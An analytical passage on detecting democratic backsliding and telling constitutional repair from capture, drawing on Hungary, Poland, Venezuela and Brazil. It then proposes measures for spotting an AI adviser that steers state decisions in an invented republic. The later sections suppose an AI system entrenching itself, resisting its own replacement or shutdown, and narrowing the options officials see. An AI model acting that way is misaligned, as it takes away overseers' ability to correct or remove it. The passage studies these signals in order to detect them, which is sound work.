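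A response can work even after a law has taken effect. In July 2018 a Polish law lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would have removed more than a third of them. The EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law in October, and the judges returned to work. Hungary had cut the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62 at the start of 2012. The same court ruled against the cut that November, but by then successors held many of the senior posts. The outcomes differed partly because the court issued an interim order in the Polish case before reaching a final judgment.

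### How much notice a draft law gives

A published bill is the best source of early warning when adoption is slow. Mexico's proposal needed an election, votes in both chambers and the approval of state legislatures, and new judges did not take office until a year after Congress had finished. Observers had time to read the text and work out who would choose the candidates.

A large majority can change courts and electoral bodies with almost no warning. Hungary's current government, which took office after Fidesz lost the April 2026 election, published the country's 17th constitutional amendment on 22 June, and parliament adopted it on 13 July. In November the same parliament passed a law on state assets 26 hours after receiving it. El Salvador's legislature dismissed constitutional judges in one evening, but the election result had been known for two months. Observers should therefore work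 out after each election how quickly the winner could change the constitution, the courts and the electoral authority without anyone else's consent.

Officials can make some changes without going through parliament, as when the Polish government refused to publish a judgment and the Venezuelan council withheld its detailed results. To catch these, an observer needs a list of dates on which something should happen, such as the deadline for publishing a ruling or the day a new voter register is due. The observer can then log a missed deadline the next morning.

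An AI adviser might gain a role in elections through an ordinary contract. In the invented republic, the electoral authority's signature may have been enough to hand it the voter register and the count. V-Dem measures the authority's independence from the government, so an authority that could not count votes without its supplier might still score well. Where governments must publish tenders, a procurement notice is the nearest equivalent to a draft law, and it can show whether the authority will keep its own copy of the register and enough trained staff to count by hand. It would be harder to detect judges letting the same adviser draft their rulings, because the court's size, appointments and jurisdiction would not change.

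### When the same event is a repair

Between July and September 2026, Hungary removed its president and several constitutional judges before their terms ended. A log of these events alone would look much like El Salvador's in 2021. It would leave out that the judges owed their seats to rules Fidesz had written for its own benefit, and that the new government had promised to restore the rule of law.

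*"Good" Court-Packing?* (Daly 2022) describes court-packing meant to reverse democratic backsliding as a paradox of constitutional repair. Such cases are a problem for dataset coders as well as lawyers. The Democratic Erosion Consortium has separate categories for reductions in judicial independence and attempts to reverse backsliding, so its coders have to decide which applies before they can record a case.

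Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) compared the new retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges with the cut Fidesz made in 2011. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) pointed out that the age limit restored a safeguard that had applied until 2012. Both descriptions are accurate, since the limit brought back an old rule and also ended the terms of four of the 15 judges on 1 September, including the court's president, Péter Polt, whose departure the prime minister had wanted.

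Lawyers who favour constitutional repair disagree about whom a government may remove. Drinóczi, in *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players*, considers how far office-holders can block reform and how much they contributed to the earlier damage. On this view, Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, was hard to remove legitimately because he could delay laws but not stop them. The case for removing the constitutional judges was stronger, provided that each judge's record was assessed. Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026) defends Sulyok's removal, citing his partiality and his failure to respond to earlier illiberal changes.

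The Helsinki Committee rejected assessing the judges individually as too subjective. It wanted to end the terms of every judge whom Fidesz had chosen without meaningful opposition involvement. Outsiders could check that criterion against the record, which makes it useful for monitoring. Applying it would also have given the new government more vacancies to fill, and the committee accepted it only if the opposition gained a real part in choosing the successors.

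### Telling repair from capture

Observers can judge a change by its effects, which are easier to establish than the government's intentions. The provisions of a single law can have different effects, so the following tests apply to one provision at a time.

To see who gains from a rule change, the observer works out who will fill the vacant posts, or win the next dispute, under the new rule. Hungary's 17th Amendment gave the Constitutional Court back the power to review tax and budget laws, which limits the government. It also barred anyone who had served 12 years in parliament from standing again. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, called this bar the amendment's most problematic provision, because it would exclude many opposition politicians at the next election but few from the governing party, Tisza.

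In July Hungary's parliament elected Pál Sonnevend to the Constitutional Court with 138 of 199 votes, days after the governing Tisza party had named him, although it had 60 days to fill the seat. According to ČT24's *Maďarský parlament schválil nového ústavního soudce. Jako za Orbána, zní kritika*, Amnesty International objected that one party had again made the choice without consulting anyone.

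A rule that applies only to predecessors deserves more suspicion than one that can disadvantage the current government before the next election. Hungary's 16th Amendment limits prime ministers to a total of eight years in office, counting from 1990. Charter97 (2026) reported that this immediately bars Orbán. The limit will also apply to his successor, Péter Magyar, but not for years.

The Constitutional Court has already used its restored power to review financial laws to constrain the government. President András Baka refused to sign the state assets law, which parliament had passed in 26 hours, and referred it to the court. On 3 December 2026 the court struck down several of the law's provisions, partly because they restricted minority investors' rights without good reason, as Vallach reported in *Maďarský Ústavný súd rozhodol o zákone o ochrane štátneho majetku*. A commentator quoted in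 Origo's *„Én a helyében boldog lennék és sikerélményem lenne* (2026) noted that the ruling was unanimous and that Tisza had chosen both the president and the judge who presided over the case.

Fidesz faced a similar ruling in October 2010 and took the court's power away within three weeks. Magyar reacted angrily and blamed lobbying by oligarchs. He promised to close the matter within days, though he later said he had not necessarily meant the court. It will be good evidence of repair if parliament corrects the provisions the judges objected to, and a strong reason for alarm if it puts a new limit on the court's powers.

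**Were outside bodies consulted early enough to affect the law?** The Hungarian government gave the public five days to comment on the 17th Amendment, though the Helsinki Committee argued that the law required at least eight. President Sulyok asked the Venice Commission for an opinion. On the day parliament voted, Népszava's *A Velencei Bizottság a korábban jelzett sürgős helyett csak rendes eljárási menetben* (2026) reported that the commission had moved his request from its urgent procedure to its ordinary one. In *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, Sereg (2026) expected the commission to consider Sulyok's questions and some from the government on 11–12 December, five months after the vote.

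Poland has been slower to repair its courts and more open to outside review. A draft bill presented in October 2025 would return about 1,200 judges to their earlier posts and make them compete again for the ones they hold, according to Brussels Signal's *Poland's ombudsman slams PM Tusk government's rule of law bill* (2025). The justice minister withdrew the draft from the Venice Commission's review, but the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked for an opinion anyway. Polskie Radio's *Poland's 'neo-judges' crisis* (2026) reported that the commission broadly supported the draft's aims. The commission recommended letting most of the judges stay in post until the new competitions were over, and letting courts review the results.

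Consultation is the easiest of these tests to misread. A government that a president can block has more reason to consult than one with a two-thirds majority, so Poland's openness may partly reflect weakness. Liberties (2026) rated Poland's progress as stagnant because the governing coalition had drafted its key laws only at the end of 2025. Governments can also ignore the advice they request. In December 2015 the Law and Justice government asked the Venice Commission about its new law on the Constitutional Tribunal, and then disregarded the criticism. Comparing the draft with the final text shows whether the advice had any effect.

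Applied to some of the changes described above, the tests give these results:

| Change | Who gains at once | Binds its author? | Outside advice before adoption? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary 2010: less review of financial laws | Government | No | No | Capture |
| El Salvador 2021: judges replaced | Government | No | No | Capture |
| Hungary 2026: review of financial laws restored | Court | Yes, within months | Five days of public comment | Repair |
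| Hungary 2026: age limit of 70 for constitutional judges | Government, which fills the seats | Yes, but only when its own judges reach 70 | Five days of public comment | Mixed |
| Hungary 2026: 12-year limit for members of parliament | Government | Barely, at the next election | Five days of public comment | Closer to capture |
| Poland 2025 draft: new competitions for judges | Depends on who runs them | Partly, if courts can review the results | Yes | Closer to repair |

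If the reading is mixed, the observer should keep the entry in the log and review it at a set point, such as when the new judges first decide a case that matters to the government. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, doubts whether turning Fidesz's methods against it will be good for Hungarian democracy. The Helsinki Committee likewise warned that a later majority could cite poorly explained removals as a precedent. Even a sincere repair can create powers that someone else could use. An AI system's human allies could also win an election by promising to clean up a captured court, and an observer would need to judge the new rules without relying on that promise.

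444's *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (2026) reported on 4 December that a 40-member body would help prepare a new Hungarian constitution. The governing party would name ten members, opposition parties in parliament six, parties outside it four, and civil society groups seven, with legal and academic institutions naming the rest. Magyar also said that the electoral law would change before the next election. Under the present system, Tisza won 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote in 2026. An observer can recalculate that result under the proposed rules, and if Tisza would have won fewer seats, the change is probably a repair.

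## Testing the signals against governments that lost power anyway

In April 2026, Tisza defeated the governing party, Fidesz, and won a two-thirds majority under electoral rules that Fidesz had written to suit itself. By then Fidesz had dominated the Constitutional Court for 13 years and the national election commission for almost 16. Some of the signals in the previous sections therefore measure how unfair an election is, not whether the government can lose it. Comparing governments that lost and left with one that lost and stayed helps to distinguish the two kinds of signal.

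### Hungary in April 2026

V-Dem has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018. Hungary's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025, the largest loss among the 44 countries that Nord and colleagues list as autocratizing. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, describes an electoral autocracy as a system in which citizens can still change the government, but the ruling party has built lasting advantages into institutions, media and the rules of competition.

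The *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the European security organisation OSCE, lists many such advantages. Public broadcasters favoured the government, and state companies' advertising repeated Fidesz's campaign messages. Parliament had redrawn more than a third of the constituencies in 2024 without an independent body, and later abolished the limits on campaign spending. The election commission refused on technical grounds to consider half of the complaints it received before the vote. The members whom Fidesz and its ally had chosen regularly voted as a bloc, while Tisza's delegate had no vote because the party had no seats in the outgoing parliament.

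Tisza campaigned freely and stood in all 106 constituencies. Observers positively assessed the voting at 99% of the polling stations they visited and nearly every count they watched. The weakest point in the voting was the postal vote of about 496,000 citizens without an address in Hungary, because anyone could hand in their ballots for them, and groups aligned with Fidesz did so.

The postal votes were too few to change who won. According to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), Tisza took 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, against 38.6% and 52 seats for Fidesz. Tisza's lead was roughly 900,000 votes, nearly twice the number of people on the postal register.

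A proportional system would have given Tisza about 106 seats. The Hungarian system gives extra seats to the largest party, which for 16 years had been Fidesz. A rule like this exaggerates a government's victories but stops protecting it once enough voters leave. Biased broadcasting, by contrast, helps the government whether or not it is ahead. In 2026 it could not make up for economic stagnation, inflation and falling living standards, which Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) gives as the main reasons for Orbán's defeat.

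Orbán congratulated Péter Magyar on election night. Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* reported that this surprised observers who had feared he would contest the result with Russian backing. Four months earlier, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) had expected election-day violations at least as serious as in previous elections, particularly if the race was close. It was not close, so nobody knows what the election commission and the Constitutional Court would have done about a lead of 20,000 votes. The election showed that a large majority could remove the government, though a narrow one might have failed to.

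### Five other elections

Brazil's election, unlike Hungary's, was close. Lula da Silva beat President Jair Bolsonaro in October 2022 by 50.9% to 49.1%. Bolsonaro never clearly conceded, and his party asked the electoral court to throw out votes from more than half of the voting machines. The court refused and fined the party. The heads of the army and the air force later testified that they had rejected Bolsonaro's proposals for overturning the result. He left the country two days before his term ended, and in 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of attempting a coup.

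Poland's Law and Justice party came first in the October 2023 election but lost its majority to a group of opposition parties led by Donald Tusk. Earlier that year it had passed a law allowing a commission to ban politicians from office over alleged Russian influence. Tusk was the obvious target, but parliament dropped the ban after protests at home and criticism from abroad. The outgoing prime minister tried to form another government, lost a confidence vote in December and left office.

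In Guatemala, the authorities kept three candidates off the ballot in 2023 but overlooked Bernardo Arévalo, who was far behind in the polls. After he won the run-off in August, prosecutors tried to suspend his party and seized ballot boxes. Indigenous organisations led weeks of road blockades, the Constitutional Court ruled that the winners must take office, and Arévalo became president in January 2024.

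The government of Mauritius ordered a block on social media shortly before the November 2024 election, after someone leaked recordings of tapped phone calls. It lifted the block a day later. The opposition won 60 of the 62 elected seats, and the prime minister conceded the day after the vote.

Venezuela's electoral council declared President Maduro re-elected in July 2024 without publishing detailed results. Opposition witnesses had collected tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, and these gave about two thirds of the vote to Edmundo González, who was standing in for María Corina Machado after she was barred from running. The armed forces backed Maduro, González went into exile, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. A year later, US forces seized Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and his government stayed in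 place.

| Election | Could the main challenger stand? | Was the count honest? | Did the security forces accept the result? | Did the loser leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but nobody asked them to resist | Yes, conceded that night |
| Poland 2023 | Yes, after parliament dropped the ban | Yes | Yes, but nobody asked them to resist | Yes, after two months |
| Brazil 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes, the army and air force chiefs refused to overturn it | Yes, without conceding |
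| Guatemala 2023 | Yes, though others could not | Yes | Yes | Yes, after attempts to annul the result |
| Mauritius 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but nobody asked them to resist | Yes, conceded the next day |
| Venezuela 2024 | No, a substitute stood | No | No | No, US forces seized him in 2026 |
| United States 2026 (Congress) | Yes | Yes, as far as is known | Not tested | Due in January 2027 |

### Which signals marked hardening

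Hungary had a captured constitutional court, biased public broadcasters and heavy use of state resources, and so, to a large extent, did Poland. These probably reduced the opposition's vote, but a big enough swing overcame them. On this evidence, they are signs of an unfair contest. They become signs of hardening when the court is willing to overturn an election result, and neither country's court had to show whether it would.

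Maduro lost the election but stayed in power because of a false count and the support of the armed forces. The ban on Machado didn't prevent his defeat at the polls, because her substitute won. Banning candidates is better evidence of what a government intends than of its ability to keep power. For example, Guatemala's authorities excluded three candidates and still lost control of the presidency.

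The signals that best identify hardening come last. Observers learned only on election night that the Venezuelan council would withhold its results, which was too late to respond. The ban came 13 months before the vote, so if a response takes six months, there were seven months in which to start one. The United States responded early enough, easing oil sanctions in October 2023 in return for promises about the election, but the response failed. The ban stayed in place, and the United States reimposed the sanctions in April 2024.

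Hungary's experience also suggests splitting one signal in two. V-Dem's indicator of an electoral authority's autonomy covers the whole institution, and Nord and colleagues list Hungary among the countries where it has worsened. But while the commission that ruled on complaints was partisan, the offices that organised the vote were efficient, and the parties had their own delegates in the polling stations. Hispán warns that good logistics cannot make up for a biased commission. That is true of fairness, but for the removal test it matters more who counts the votes. Months ahead, observers can check whether each party may watch the count and keep a signed copy of the result, and whether the authority must publish results for every polling station.

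Even these safeguards are not enough. Venezuelan witnesses had copies of the tally sheets proving who had won, but the winner still did not take office.

The security forces are harder to judge in advance. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) report in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that the number of military personnel in senior government posts rose by 438 under Bolsonaro. In March 2021 he replaced his defence minister, and all three service chiefs left the next day. Two of the three chiefs in office after the 2022 election refused to help him stay in power, but an observer would still have had good reason to raise the alarm. Prosecutors accused the third, the head of the navy, of offering his support, and the court convicted him too.

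### The American midterms

In November 2026 the Republicans lost both houses of Congress while holding the presidency. This was the first national election since the 2024 vote that V-Dem's latest scores describe. A government that controlled the count would probably not have lost both chambers.

The midterms did not test whether a president who loses will leave office, because President Trump was not on the ballot. A government can also lose a legislature without losing much power. Venezuela's opposition won two thirds of the seats in the National Assembly in December 2015, and the government accepted an honest count, which would have reassured anyone looking only at elections. Before the new members took their seats, the outgoing assembly appointed 13 judges to the supreme court. The court then annulled one law after another, and in October 2016 the electoral council suspended a referendum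 on removing President Maduro.

American courts are far more independent than Venezuela's were, so the comparison is a reason to keep watching but doesn't predict the same outcome. From January 2027, a Congress with different leaders can use powers that the outgoing one often left unused. Observers can record whether officials answer its subpoenas and whether the administration spends money as Congress directs. If officials refused and the courts failed to correct them, that would be a much worse sign than anything in the election result.

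### How often declining democracies break down

Of the 44 countries autocratizing in 2025, 28 were democracies when their decline began. Nord and colleagues report that democracy has broken down in 15 of those 28. Eight of the other 13 joined the list only in the past two years, so their declines may not be over.

Breakdown here means that a country's scores have fallen below the line between democracy and autocracy, and that it has then held an election as an autocracy or remained one for several years. This is different from hardening. Hungary is one of the 15. The V-Dem team also counts Mauritius as a breakdown that voters quickly reversed. So two of the five governments in the table that lost and left were already running what V-Dem classed as autocracies.

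Other counts give very different rates. A policy brief from the V-Dem Institute covers only declines that began in democracies and whose outcome is known. *Unity makes strength* (Panzano and Tomini, 2026) includes smaller declines, using a threshold of 0.05 on the Electoral Democracy Index instead of the usual 0.1. It also counts a democracy that is still declining as having survived so far.

| Declines counted | Number | Breakdowns | Share |
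|---|---|---|---|
| Under way in 2025 (Nord and colleagues) | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| Outcome known, 1994–2023 (V-Dem Institute) | 49 | 41 | 84% |
| 2000–2023, usual threshold (Panzano and Tomini) | 52 | 27 | 52% |
| 2000–2023, lower threshold, with data on resistance (Panzano and Tomini) | 69 | 26 | 38% |

The 84% is the best guide to how declines end once they are large enough for the ERT list, though it includes military coups. The lower figures are partly due to declines that are still under way. The last row is the most relevant for judging where a modest fall in the scores will lead, and it suggests that most such falls have not led to breakdown so far.

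### How often they recover

The V-Dem Institute found that democracy returned soon after 54% of the breakdowns since 1994. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) studied a wider pattern they call a democratic turnaround, in which a substantial decline in democracy is followed within five years of its end by a substantial improvement that is partly a reaction to it. They found 98 turnarounds between 1900 and 2022. Almost half of all declines turned around, as did 70% of those in the last 30 years. The published version raises these figures to 52% and 73%, according to the abstract quoted in Jezebel's *Study*.

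These figures include declines in countries that were never democratic, so they don't show that nearly three quarters of would-be autocrats lose power. Bianchi and colleagues point out that 36 of 68 reversals in one version of the data began and ended without democracy. A ruler can also stay in office while a country's score recovers, as President Talon did during Benin's slight recovery.

The research on timing is more useful for early warning. The average turnaround came about five years after the decline began. The V-Dem Institute wrote in January 2025 that after ten years reversal "becomes close to impossible", with Bolivia as a possible exception. Hungary's decline had lasted 16 years when Orbán lost. His defeat shows that voters can still remove a government after more than ten years of decline. It doesn't yet refute V-Dem's claim, which is about a return to earlier levels of democracy.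 V-Dem's first scores for Hungary under the new government are due in March 2027.

### What resistance adds

Panzano and Tomini asked what the surviving democracies had in common. They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome. For each of the 69 declines, they recorded whether judges or officials resisted, whether opposition parties resisted or the ruling party split, whether there were peaceful or violent protests, and whether foreign governments or organisations applied pressure. They counted a form of resistance as more present than absent if there was at least one recorded event.

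No form of resistance was present in every case where democracy survived. The most reliable combination was resistance by judges or officials, together with peaceful protest and either political opposition or foreign pressure, which accounted for 20 of the 43 cases. In Poland, the main example, judges defied the government, large crowds protested, EU institutions applied pressure and the opposition parties cooperated. Judges and officials acting alone accounted for only two cases. Some democracies survived with hardly any organised resistance because their leaders did not want to go further or lacked the means.

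The result is weaker than it looks because many of the 43 were still declining when the data ended. Under the usual threshold, only seven democracies had finished declining without a breakdown. When Panzano and Tomini left out the unfinished cases, the broad combination held up best. The method also cannot show that resistance caused survival, since protesting and suing are easier where the government has done less damage. Resistance by several kinds of institution at once is a reason to think the government can still be removed, but a lack of such resistance does not prove that removal is impossible.

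### The objection that these cases were picked

Five of the six foreign elections are in the table because the government lost and left. Choosing cases this way could make a captured court look harmless, even though courts in Venezuela and El Salvador helped presidents stay in power.

A single such case can still disprove a general claim. Orbán lost and left office despite a captured constitutional court and a partisan election commission, so those advantages do not always make a government impossible to remove. But such cases cannot show how often governments with those advantages lose. To find out, a researcher would have to list every government that had captured its constitutional court, including those in Serbia and Türkiye if they qualify, and follow each through its next elections.

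The last of the four questions is the outcome itself, and the second and third are so close to it that they are bound to look like good predictors. A fair test would have observers answer the first three a year before each election, using only what was public at the time. Many of them would have got Hungary wrong. Venezuela's was the only government in the comparison that refused to leave, so we can't tell which of its differences from the others mattered most.

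### What a defeated government leaves behind

A government can lose office without losing control. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) noted that when Orbán conceded, his appointees still held the presidency, the prosecution service, the supreme court and the State Audit Office. The elected members of the election commission had terms running to 2031. Tisza could change this only because it had more than the 133 seats needed to amend the constitution. A proportional result would have given it 106 seats, enough to govern but not to replace these officials.

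Holdovers from Law and Justice's rule constrained Tusk's government in Poland. President Duda, an ally of the party, could veto the government's laws, and the Constitutional Tribunal obstructed its changes to public media. Bianchi and colleagues list such holdovers among the reasons democratic recoveries fail. They found that nearly 90% of the countries that had returned to democracy since 1994 did not maintain their regained level of democracy for five years. The two that did, Mali and Malawi, stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

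An AI adviser could be a holdover that is harder to remove. Suppose the invented republic had held an honest election in year five, and the president had lost and left. All four answers in the table would be yes, but the new ministers would still depend on the adviser to pay pensions and keep the voter register. Elections can remove an AI system's human allies and still leave the state dependent on the system, so a case that involves an AI system needs a fifth question: could the next government run the state without it?

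The adviser might also have less reason than a politician to accept defeat. Orbán lost office in 2002, returned in 2010 and has said he will carry on in opposition. Conceding is easier for a party that expects another chance than for a system that may not get one because its opponents have promised to switch it off.

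## Finding signs that an AI system is directing the change

A new government soon finds out whether it can run the state without the AI adviser its predecessors installed. Observers need to know this earlier. They also want to know whether the adviser influenced what those predecessors did, which the institutional signals don't show.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, concentrates on people who use AI to seize power. Its main concerns are AI systems loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties built into systems that others rely on, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. Research on "gradual disempowerment", including 2025 work by a team led by Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas that The Decoder summarises in *Study warns*, describes a loss of control that nobody has to plan. As AI replaces human work and judgement in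 the economy, culture and government, those institutions depend less on people, who then lose influence over them. The team called for ways to measure this loss, but most of the measures researchers have suggested are still proposals without data.

### Officials who stop overruling the AI

The simplest measure is how often officials reject what an AI system recommends. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking that rate over time, along with how long people have to decide and how many kinds of decisions the system handles. He cares more about the trend than about any single delegation, because millions of reasonable delegations can together leave no human really deciding anything.

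The time reviewers spend on each decision can show that human review is only a formality. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that authorities use in countries from the United States to China. One of them, Lavender, recommended military targets to the Israeli army in Gaza. The army said that analysts verified each target against international law and its own rules. According to investigative reports, the analysts spent 20 seconds checking that the target was male.

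A falling override rate is harder to interpret, because officials also overrule an adviser less often when it improves. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 10% of cases, and officials catch 80% of its mistakes and wrongly reject 2% of its sound recommendations. They overrule it in 9.8% of cases. If the adviser improves until it is wrong in 2% of cases, the override rate drops to 3.6%. If the adviser stays the same but officials get careless and catch only 20% of its mistakes, the rate drops to 3.8%. An observer who saw only the override rate could not tell which had happened.

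An auditor could tell attentive officials from careless ones by planting known errors among an AI system's recommendations, much as airports test their screeners with fake weapons. Out of 100 planted errors, the attentive officials would catch about 80 and the careless ones about 20. If an official approved a planted error, the auditor would have to cancel it before it harmed anyone, which limits the method to decisions that take effect slowly.

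Planted errors still won't reveal what Boudreaux calls agenda control, where the AI has no vote but shapes which options people see. Officials can't object that an option is missing if they have never heard of it. A group working without the adviser could draw up its own list of options for a sample of decisions. If officials who see both lists often choose an option found only on the group's list, the adviser has been narrowing their choices.

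### One model behind several institutions

Horizontal accountability needs institutions that are able to disagree. If a ministry, the audit office that checks it and the court that hears appeals against it all consult the same model, a bias in that model can affect the decisions of all three. This takes only a few procurement contracts, whereas a president who wanted the same result would have to make appointments at each institution, which people would notice.

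Observers could list the pairs of institutions in which one checks the other and count how many pairs use the same model for that work. They would have to check which model each supplier provides, since several contractors may resell the same one. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes how a state can come to depend on a few companies for chips, cloud computing and the model itself. Two ministries that use different models might therefore still rely on the same company's data centres.

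The draft also points out that a government that buys a model also gets the developer's values. The developer decides what the model will refuse to do and which views it treats as legitimate, and these defaults matter most when the buyer lacks the skill to change them. Governments can reduce the problem by adapting a model whose weights anyone can download, but they still need chips, and someone still has to choose the model's values.

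Many governments have long bought their office software from one company, so sharing a supplier is not suspicious in itself. It is worth counting how many branches of a state share a supplier for models that advise on the substance of decisions. Where governments publish tenders, the data for this count are available, but as far as is known nobody has compiled them.

### Fewer people who could refuse

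When software replaces clerks or police analysts who might have refused an unlawful order, their removal wouldn't appear in a log of purges, because the government gives cost as the reason and appoints no loyalists. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare the effect to oil wealth. States that rely on oil revenue instead of broad taxation tend to be less accountable, apparently because they need less from their citizens. But the oil evidence is about money, so it can't show how much a reduced need for clerks would matter.

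An observer could measure the change by choosing a few sensitive actions, such as stopping a pension or striking names off the voter register, and counting how many people must cooperate for each one. If removing 10,000 names once took 40 clerks and now takes one administrator, 39 fewer people can refuse.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose tracking how far humans make up the "decisive coalitions", the groups able to settle a decision, in each area of life. But just counting the human members could mislead. If three members of an all-human panel of five always adopt the AI's recommendation, that recommendation wins every majority vote.

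Their other proposal, which is closer to the removal test, is for organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. This requires keeping the expertise and institutional knowledge to do so. A ministry could test this with a drill, for example by paying one district's pensions for a month without its AI adviser. It could then publish how long the switch took, how many payments failed and how many staff knew the procedure. In the invented republic, a drill soon after the adviser took over benefits would have exposed the dependence months before a minister discovered it by ordering a shutdown.

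### Legal protection against shutdown

An AI system's human allies can pass laws that make it hard to switch off. Observers should record who may order a shutdown, whose consent they need, how much notice the contract requires and what the state would have to pay. Some protection is reasonable, since a junior official shouldn't be able to turn off a hospital's systems on impulse. Protection becomes a warning sign when no elected body can still end the arrangement.

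Existing laws offer only partial parallels. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts intelligence and law enforcement from its limits on handling such data. Moscow had presented Sfera, the metro's facial-recognition payment system, as a convenience for passengers, but Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for protesting. The exemption shields the police from scrutiny, but the government could still switch Sfera off at any time.

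A system can also become hard to remove because nobody is in charge of all of it. The American company Flock Safety has licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and its customers include police, businesses and homeowners' associations. Sania and colleagues found that this scattered network is difficult to regulate or dismantle as a whole. A list of who has the power to shut down each system should therefore include systems where nobody has that power.

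Of the six AI systems in one study, city officials formally dismantled only one, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud detector SlimmeCheck, after audits found bias. Outside experts also evaluated British police forces' facial-recognition vans, but use of the vans is still growing. Scrutiny can evidently help get a system removed, but it doesn't guarantee removal. The study is small and leaves features that limit abuse for later research. It describes what people do with AI and gives no evidence of a system pursuing its own goals.

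### Evaluators who lose access

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, warns that companies will use their best models internally first, and perhaps only internally. Power could then build up inside a company without anyone outside detecting it. The report recommends that companies tell selected government agencies about a system's capabilities, test results and safeguards before using it internally. According to *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger thezvi, Apollo has since called for companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated.

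In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, though each kept some power to redact what the evaluators publish. Observers can track which models the evaluators may test, whether those include unreleased ones, whether the evaluators can see training data and internal records, and how long the company can delay publication.

A company may cut access for ordinary reasons, such as a security breach or a trade secret. The cut is more worrying if government departments are relying more heavily on that company's models at the same time. Many government systems never had any access to lose. Sania and colleagues found little public information about how most of the six systems they studied were designed or tested, in democracies as well as autocracies.

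### Supporters who resist a model's retirement

This signal has at least one small precedent. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. A few months earlier, OpenAI had rolled back an update to the same model because it flattered users too much. Customers have campaigned to save many discontinued products, and attachment to a familiar product is enough to explain the protest.

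Political movements also grow out of ordinary attachments, so it would help to record what supporters are prepared to do. Funding candidates, or ignoring an instruction to switch a system off, takes far more commitment than signing a petition. Observers should also find out whether any supporters hold posts with authority over the shutdown, and whether the model wrote the campaign's material or chose its targets. Only the last question bears on whether an AI is directing the campaign, and it is the hardest to answer without access to private conversations.

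The table sums up the state of the evidence for the six signals.

| Signal | What to measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Officials rarely overrule the AI | Override rate, time per decision, planted errors caught | Individual cases such as Lavender, no series across governments |
| One model serves several branches | Pairs of checking and checked bodies with the same model | Tenders in some countries, no known count |
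| Fewer people could refuse | People needed for each sensitive action, results of drills | Staffing figures, otherwise a proposal without data |
| Legal protection against shutdown | Who can order it, with whose consent and at what cost | Partial parallels, no known law protecting an AI system for its own sake |
| Evaluators lose access | Models and records open to them, freedom to publish | Recent agreements, too new to show a trend |
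| Supporters resist a retirement | Costly actions, supporters in official posts | One consumer protest |

Nobody has tested any of the six indicators as a predictor of hardening. There are no outcomes to test them on, so any alarm threshold would be a guess. Until that changes, the drill is probably the most useful, because it directly measures whether an institution could manage without the system.

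### Four explanations for the same advice

All six signals could appear without any AI system having goals of its own. A leader might be using AI to gain power, a company promoting its product, or officials relying on a good tool. Ordinary reliance can still be harmful. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a future in which people hand over one task after another until they are only thoughtless "approvers".

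The right response depends on whether the cause is a biased AI system, an ambitious president, or a company with influence over the president. Replacing the model would deal with a biased system but leave an ambitious president in place. If the company is the cause, it would have the same influence over the next president after this one was voted out.

| Explanation | Whom the advice favours when interests conflict | What should change the advice |
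|---|---|---|
| An AI system pursuing its own ends | The system, even at a cost to the leader and the company | A different model |
| A leader using AI | The leader | A new leader, or removing the leader's instructions |
| A company's interest | The provider | A different provider |
| Ordinary reliance | Nobody consistently | Better information |

Most decisions don't show whether the adviser's recommendations serve the president, the company, the AI system or the ministry. Extending the adviser's contract, for example, suits the president, pays the company and keeps the system running, and it may also be the best choice for the ministry. Only decisions where these interests conflict help to tell them apart. If the adviser recommends a cheaper rival for part of its own work, that is evidence that neither the company's interest nor an AI system's wish to keep its role is driving the advice.

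The company and the system are the hardest pair to tell apart. Their interests might diverge when the company wants to replace an old model. A system that valued its own survival would have a reason to argue against being replaced, while one that served the company would support it. But a system with its own aims could also accept replacement if it expected its successor to pursue them. The two explanations can also overlap. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chief executive believes he is using an AI system that is actually using him.

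### Records of advice and appointments

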